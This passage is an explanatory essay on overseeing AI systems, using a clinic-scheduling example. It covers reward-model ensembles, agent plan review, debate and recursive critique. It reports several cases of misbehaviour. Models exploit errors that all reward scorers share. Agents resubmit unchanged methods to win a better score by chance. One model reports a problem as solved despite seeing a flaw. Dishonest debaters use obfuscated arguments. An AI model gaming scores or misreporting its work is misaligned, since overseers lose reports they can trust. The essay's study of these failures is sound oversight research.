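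The result changes if the manager had tried the goal on this list of patients. Suppose the manager could have written either version, and β is 0.02 for each minute of waiting. By the formula, a manager who wanted all minutes to count equally would have written the clinic's actual goal 86% of the time, compared with 23% for a manager who wanted the extra weight. A scheduler that starts from even odds should then be 79% confident that the clinic meant what it wrote. How strong the written goal is as evidence therefore depends on which patients its author had in mind.

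This inference goes wrong if the manager saw the schedule but never noticed who came last. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their simple model of designers' errors leaves out systematic mistakes. The method also can't work unless the true goal, or something close to it, is among the candidates. A language model could perhaps use its medical knowledge to propose a goal that protects frail patients, which a robot choosing between weights for grass and dirt could not do.

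### Several reward models

Developers of language models often combine several reward models, which usually learn from people's choices between answers. Each reward model is in effect a different estimate of what people want. Developers hope that combining them will prevent reward hacking, in which a language model in training earns a high score just by exploiting one estimate's mistakes.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained five small language models from scratch, starting each from different random numbers and a different sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each, making 25 for each task and model size. These reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but often disagreed about answers from a language model trained to get high scores.

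On one task, the researchers generated many summaries of each Reddit post and picked the one with the highest score. A larger reward model then compared that summary with an ordinary one. The larger model preferred the picked summary 85.3% of the time when one scorer had picked it, 87.3% when five scorers with the same early training had, and 90% when the five had different early training. The larger model had learned from the same human choices as the scorers, so it may have shared some of their mistakes.

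Every member of the ensemble also rewarded some of the same faults. In the human comparisons for a chat assistant, about 8% of the answers were lists, but after training against the ensemble, the assistant gave lists about half the time. Summaries doubled in length on one task. On another, where the scorers rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out figures, which is an easy way to avoid getting them wrong.

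The scorers for the chat assistant and the Reddit summaries were trained on comparisons between ordinary answers. Training the language model then moved it towards unusual answers, where those comparisons gave little guidance, and all the scorers extrapolated in the same way. On the Reddit task, for instance, people had slightly preferred longer summaries, but the comparisons didn't show when a summary becomes too long.

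The limit on correlated votes also applies to averaged scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits each scorer's error into a part shared by all scorers and a part of its own. Adding scorers averages out the individual parts but does not reduce the shared part. Disagreement between scorers depends only on the individual parts, so scorers that agree perfectly can still be wrong.

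The scores alone can't reveal the shared part of the reviewers' errors either. If five reviewers all give a schedule 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and each reviewer overrated it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling these two cases apart requires outside evidence of quality or further assumptions about the errors.

Searching through many candidates makes the problem worse, because the system tends to pick those that the scorers overrate. If the scorers have no constant bias and the system picks the best-scoring of K candidates, that candidate's score can exceed its true quality by an average of up to √(2v log K), where v measures the spread of the scorers' average error. When v is 1, the limit is about 2.1 for ten candidates and 3.7 for a thousand. So if the clinic's scheduler generated more schedules, it might only get better at exploiting its reviewers' shared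 mistake.

Other recent experiments fit this account. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned school mathematics from the scores of several evaluators. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell with further training while the evaluators' scores kept rising. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes retraining a reward model on examples of the tricks that had fooled it. Most of the tricks the language model then found were new.

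Ensembles work better when their members' biases differ. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) reports that an ensemble gave the best results in training models to fill in missing parts of pictures. One of its scorers favoured dim, simple images in muted colours, while another led one model to produce images that were too bright and crowded. The researchers think averaging the scorers' choices cancelled such biases. Averaging could not have cancelled a bias that all the scorers shared, such as a preference for bright pictures.

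### Reviewers told to look for harm

Seth Herd's *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* (2023) proposed that fresh instances of a model should review the plans of AI agents, which are systems that make plans and carry them out with tools. The reviewer sees the plan but not the discussion that led to it, so that discussion can't influence the reviewer directly.

Herd suggests asking one instance how the plan could fail to achieve its goals and what its worst side effect could be. Other instances, given slightly different prompts, estimate how likely that side effect is, and a program averages their estimates. If the danger is too great, the system revises the plan or asks a person. Reviewers could also consider different things the user might have meant by the goal.

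This is a proposal, not an experiment, and Herd acknowledges its weaknesses. The review makes an agent safer only if its goals include some about safety. Wording such as "very safe and beneficial" in a plan might sway the reviewer. Developers would also be tempted to weaken a review that cost too much or blocked too many plans. Even if the review kept the agent to its goals, the agent could still understand them differently from its creators. One reader replied that common sense would not be enough for complicated plans, and that reviewers should be given whole textbooks on the relevant subjects. That would help with the clinic, but it would make each review more expensive.

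A prompt that asks about the worst side effect makes the reviewer like a devil's advocate on a committee. An appointed critic objects whether or not the proposal is bad, which is a problem. A colleague who really disagrees is more likely to object when something is wrong, perhaps because they know something the others don't. They can also drop the objection once somebody answers it.

Models show a similar difference. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, if a tenth of the questions were faulty, about one in eight objections from the model instructed to challenge premises would be right. In one of Yang and Wang's runs, Sonnet 5.5, without that instruction, rejected 27 of 30 impossible problems and one of 30 valid ones. If a tenth of the problems were impossible, three in four of its objections would be right. The models and tasks differed, so the instruction can't account for the whole gap. But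 the gap gives developers a reason to measure how often a critic objects to sound work before they rely on it.

Unlike human colleagues, fresh instances of one model have the same training, so telling one of them to disagree doesn't give it separate experience to draw on. In the debates described earlier, adding a devil's advocate lowered accuracy for all five models. But an instruction can make a model use knowledge it otherwise wouldn't, as when o4-mini went from reporting 4% of flaws to 74%. Assigned critics can therefore be an easy source of possible objections, as long as someone sorts the good ones from the bad.

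### Catching the clinic's fault

Each method would need different information to catch the problem with the clinic's goal.

| Method | Would it catch the fault? | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Checking for false premises | Probably not, since the goal contains no false statement | A definition of a flaw that includes missing considerations |
| Comparing different models' schedules | Only if the schedules differ | A second rule that conflicts with the first, such as one about protecting frail patients |
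| Considering several possible goals | Yes, if one of them protects frail patients | Enough medical knowledge to propose that goal, and a record of the days on which the manager tried the written one |
| Combining several reward models | Only if enough of them mark the schedule down | Ratings of schedules from people who had thought about frail patients |
| Asking a fresh instance about side effects | Probably | The patient's record, some medical knowledge and permission to object to the goal |

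Asking about side effects looks like the most practical choice, because current models already have much of the medical knowledge and the clinic has the records. But it would lead to the same objection at a clinic where a nurse sees every patient with complex needs in the morning, so the manager would still have to decide whether the objection applied.

The clinic's software would also need a place to record the objection. If a reviewer could only mark a schedule "approved" or "not approved" based on its average wait, it might do what Fable 5.1 did with the beam problem. Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, but still reported the problem as solved.

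## What outside evidence and human judgement add

Reviewers are no longer a closed group if the clinic's manager tells them whether a nurse sees patients with complex needs each morning. In the example of the two clinics, reviewers that couldn't ask the manager were right half the time on average, however many there were. A single reviewer that asks and gets a true answer can be right at both clinics.

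New information can also come from running a program, looking something up, measuring results or listening to the people affected. In every case, somebody has to decide what to run, look up, measure or ask.

### Tests, documents, results and complaints

A test compares what a system does with what somebody expected. The clinic could simulate a day's appointments and find that two patients share a slot, or that one long visit delays everyone after it. But the schedule that puts the frailest patient last has an average wait of 15 minutes, so it would pass a test that requires an average under 20. The simulation would expose that problem only if its programmer made it report waits separately for different kinds of patient, and somebody read the report.

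Documents such as a medical guideline on when to see frail patients can supply considerations that the goal leaves out. But somebody still chooses which documents the reviewers can search, and manuals on queueing would mostly offer better ways to shorten the queue. A document may also not apply to the case. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical debate between two models over a piece of code. One defends the code by citing the documentation of a library (a collection of ready-made code), and the other replies that the installed version of the library behaves differently. A person can settle this by checking which version is installed, without understanding the rest of the program.

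Rereading the evidence doesn't always improve an answer. In Shin's experiment with scientific claims, it prevented most of the damage self-questioning would otherwise have done, but it didn't make GPT-4o's answers better supported than a single unreviewed response.

Results can reveal harm that nobody predicted. If the clinic counted emergency admissions, it might find that they were more common among patients seen last. But it would have to decide to count them, and its existing measure could improve while care got worse. If the patient with complex needs gives up and goes home, and the clinic averages only the waits of patients the doctor saw, the average falls from 15 minutes to 10.

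Patients can report problems that the clinic doesn't measure, such as missing the last bus home. Whether the clinic learns about these problems depends on whom it asks and how. A survey handed out after each appointment misses everyone who gave up on coming, and a rating out of five leaves no room for an explanation.

Results correct mistaken assumptions more reliably in some fields than in others. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to drop the idea. This kind of correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

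Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are mainly concerned with alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Developers can't safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much they can infer from the results about the system's behaviour elsewhere.

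### Agents improving scores that people chose

AI agents can achieve a lot when suitable substitutes exist. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten faults in smaller models. These included deception, leaking private information and sycophancy, which here meant giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

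Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received scores from a separate program. The agents then read one another's results and tried again, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours.

The researchers chose the faults and picked three to five benchmarks for each. They measured progress on a benchmark as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

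closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks using the geometric mean, which multiplies the n fractions together and takes the nth root. Suppose one method closes 0.5 of the gap on each of three benchmarks, while another closes 0.9, 0.6 and 0. Both have an ordinary average of 0.5, but the second has a geometric mean of 0. The formula therefore made agents look for methods that helped on every benchmark. A method also failed if it clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

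For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When agents worked on only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not carry over.

The agents also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults the researchers tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Much of the agents' advantage may have come from seeing their scores.

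Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system while agents worked on sycophancy. Without the forum where agents read one another's results, the share of the gap that agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Without an initial survey of the literature, it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. These results are weak evidence about which information helped, because each figure comes from a single run and the two starting scores differ by about as much as the forum's apparent effect.

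In another comparison, 30 runs that started from a person's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents apparently did not need people to suggest methods, but they did need people to say what counted as a fault. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to improve when a fault has no benchmark, and suggest training a model to predict new faults from those of earlier AI systems. Somebody would still have to decide whether a predicted behaviour was a fault.

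The agents also had to be checked for cheating, which a monitor and a second review found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance.

### Debate before a human judge

Where no benchmark exists, a person may have to judge the work, and critics could help. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a contest for questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two AI agents state their answers, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards that agent. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

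In one example of a debate, Alice and Bob advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Without the debate, the judge might have missed both the problem and its solution.

A short debate can sometimes settle a question that would take far too long to check in full. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can add and test individual numbers, but has no time to test them all. Alice must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, identifies one. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until one number is left for the judge to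 test. This takes about twenty splits for a million numbers and about forty for a trillion.

Irving and colleagues show that, in theory, a judge limited to quick checks could use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, even if solving them takes an enormous amount of time.

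In a first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a lying debater each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about them, which made the liar's task harder than in ordinary conversation.

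Results with human judges have been mixed. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a 2022 experiment found that debate did not make judges more accurate, while a 2023 experiment using the same set of reading questions found that it did. The earlier debates lasted only one or two turns. In the later ones, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes, debaters could quote from the text and the judge could take part.

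Whether debate could correct the clinic's goal depends on what the judge asks. If the question is which schedule has the shortest average wait, an honest debater has to defend putting the patient with complex needs last. A debater can win by pointing out who always goes last if the judge instead asks which schedule the clinic should use. That objection could also win under the suggested instruction to reward "the most useful true thing", but only if the judge considers it useful.

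Irving and colleagues worry that judges may accept false statements they already believe, and they ask whether debate could move people away from mistaken moral views. They suggest using several judges, training them, or finding out which questions people judge badly. They also note that a debate can't settle how a coin landed if nobody reveals it. Similarly, if neither debater knows whether the clinic has a nurse, the judge can't find out from their debate.

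### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A lying debater may be able to mislead the judge without saying anything obviously false. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) identifies the main danger as obfuscated arguments, which both debaters know are flawed even though neither has enough computing power to find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in 2020.

Suppose an argument has a thousand steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random will find the mistake only 1% of the time. An honest debater can say that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

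In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computing. However, debaters must write out the whole argument in a form a person could judge. A model defending a large program, for example, would have to explain how every part of it worked.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a debate in which a prover breaks its claim into smaller claims and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability, say whether it is too high or too low, and defend that view in the next round. If the prover has hidden a flaw that neither side can find, the estimator can assign low probabilities, and the prover cannot show that any particular one is unreasonable.

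But some sound arguments also fail. An argument that needs a hundred independent claims to be true has about a 90% chance of holding if each claim has a 99.9% chance. If the estimator assigns each claim 99% instead, the estimated chance for the whole argument drops to about 37%. The proof therefore guarantees success only for provers with a "stable" argument, one that small changes in these probabilities would not overturn. An earlier version defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong, and three of the researchers corrected the error.

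The proof treats human judgements as the truth and offers a way to extend them to questions too large for a person to check. If the judge believes that only the average wait matters, a perfect debate will extend that belief to more complicated schedules.

### Critiques of critiques

People can also use AI critiques outside a contest, as contractors did with CriticGPT when looking for bugs. But people may be unable to judge a critique of work they don't understand.

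Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether a critique of a critique is easier to produce than the critique itself. They recruited 32 graduates to answer multiple-choice questions. In the critique stage, a participant read two people's answers and gave a reasoned judgement. In the next stage, a participant also read two of these critiques before deciding. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns show votes that took about as much total work as a critique of critiques.

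| Test | One answer | One critique | Critique of critiques | Vote on answers | Vote on critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

Critiques clearly helped, but the evidence for critiques of critiques is weaker. Their largest lead over a vote on critiques was four points, in mathematics. Each test had 64 questions, so that lead was fewer than three questions.

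The researchers then gave the same people harder questions, along with answers and critiques from two Qwen models. Both models did better on these questions than the people did alone.

| Test and model | People alone | Model alone | People reading answers | People reading critiques | People reading critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8 | 46.1 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
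| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8 | 63.3 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, smaller model | 34.4 | 52.3 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, larger model | 34.4 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

In every row, people who read the model's answers did better than either the people or the model alone, which is encouraging for human oversight of more capable systems. Extra levels of critique were less reliable, and in three of the four rows the last level did worse than the one before. The researchers had also removed questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. This excluded the cases where all of a model's answers share a mistake, which are the hardest for a reader to correct.

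Experiments with AI critics suggest how hard those cases can be. On questions that the models often got wrong, a critic that read one right and one wrong answer gave the right answer 42.3% of the time for Gemma2 9B and 55.5% for Qwen2.5 14B. When both answers were wrong, the figures fell to 13.6% and 1.1%. These are small models from 2024, and a newer critic might do better. Still, if a manager receives two schedules that both put the frailest patient last, a critic may not propose a different order.

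### Who may change the goal

A correct objection changes nothing until somebody with authority acts on it. At the clinic, that might be the manager or a health authority that sets waiting-time targets. With a chatbot that millions of people use, the company usually decides. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One*, an opinion essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that developers should settle who gets to write a model's rules before working out how to make the model follow them.

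The essay proposes that an independent institution convene a panel of ordinary people from different regions and backgrounds. The panel would spend months on basic questions, such as what counts as harm and which limits no company may override. The model is Ireland, where 99 randomly chosen citizens considered the law on abortion and about two-thirds of voters later backed their recommendation in a referendum. According to the essay, the Collective Intelligence Project piloted public input on AI in 2023 through OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme.

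The organisers of such a panel still decide whom to invite, what to ask and how to count the answers. At the clinic, the three patients with short visits wait 0, 10 and 20 minutes under the existing schedule, and would wait 40, 50 and 60 if the patient with complex needs went first. If all four patients voted for the schedule that gave them the shortest wait, the existing one would win three to one. If the clinic instead asked whether the existing schedule could harm anyone, one patient's answer might be enough to make it reconsider the schedule.

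The essay's writer saw a similar problem while working at Arbitrum, an online organisation that makes decisions by vote. The writer reports that only about a tenth of members took part in votes, and that one allocation of funds passed because its proposers held the necessary voting tokens. This is one insider's view, but it illustrates how voting rules can determine whose objections count.

People also have their own assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human reviewers share biases and are systematically wrong on some tasks. Consulting more people may then help as little as adding more copies of a model. Training can make this worse, because an AI system that learns to win human approval will tend to keep the errors people don't notice.

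Human judgement helped make Anthropic's early assistant evasive, but the researchers who noticed the problem could also rewrite the crowdworkers' instructions.

At the clinic, the person who notices a problem may have no such power. A receptionist may see the same frail patients go home each evening without an appointment, while the manager may not know this is happening. The essay recommends that AI companies adopt a formal procedure for amending a model's rules and include outsiders in it. A clinic could similarly let any member of staff or patient require the manager to review the goal.
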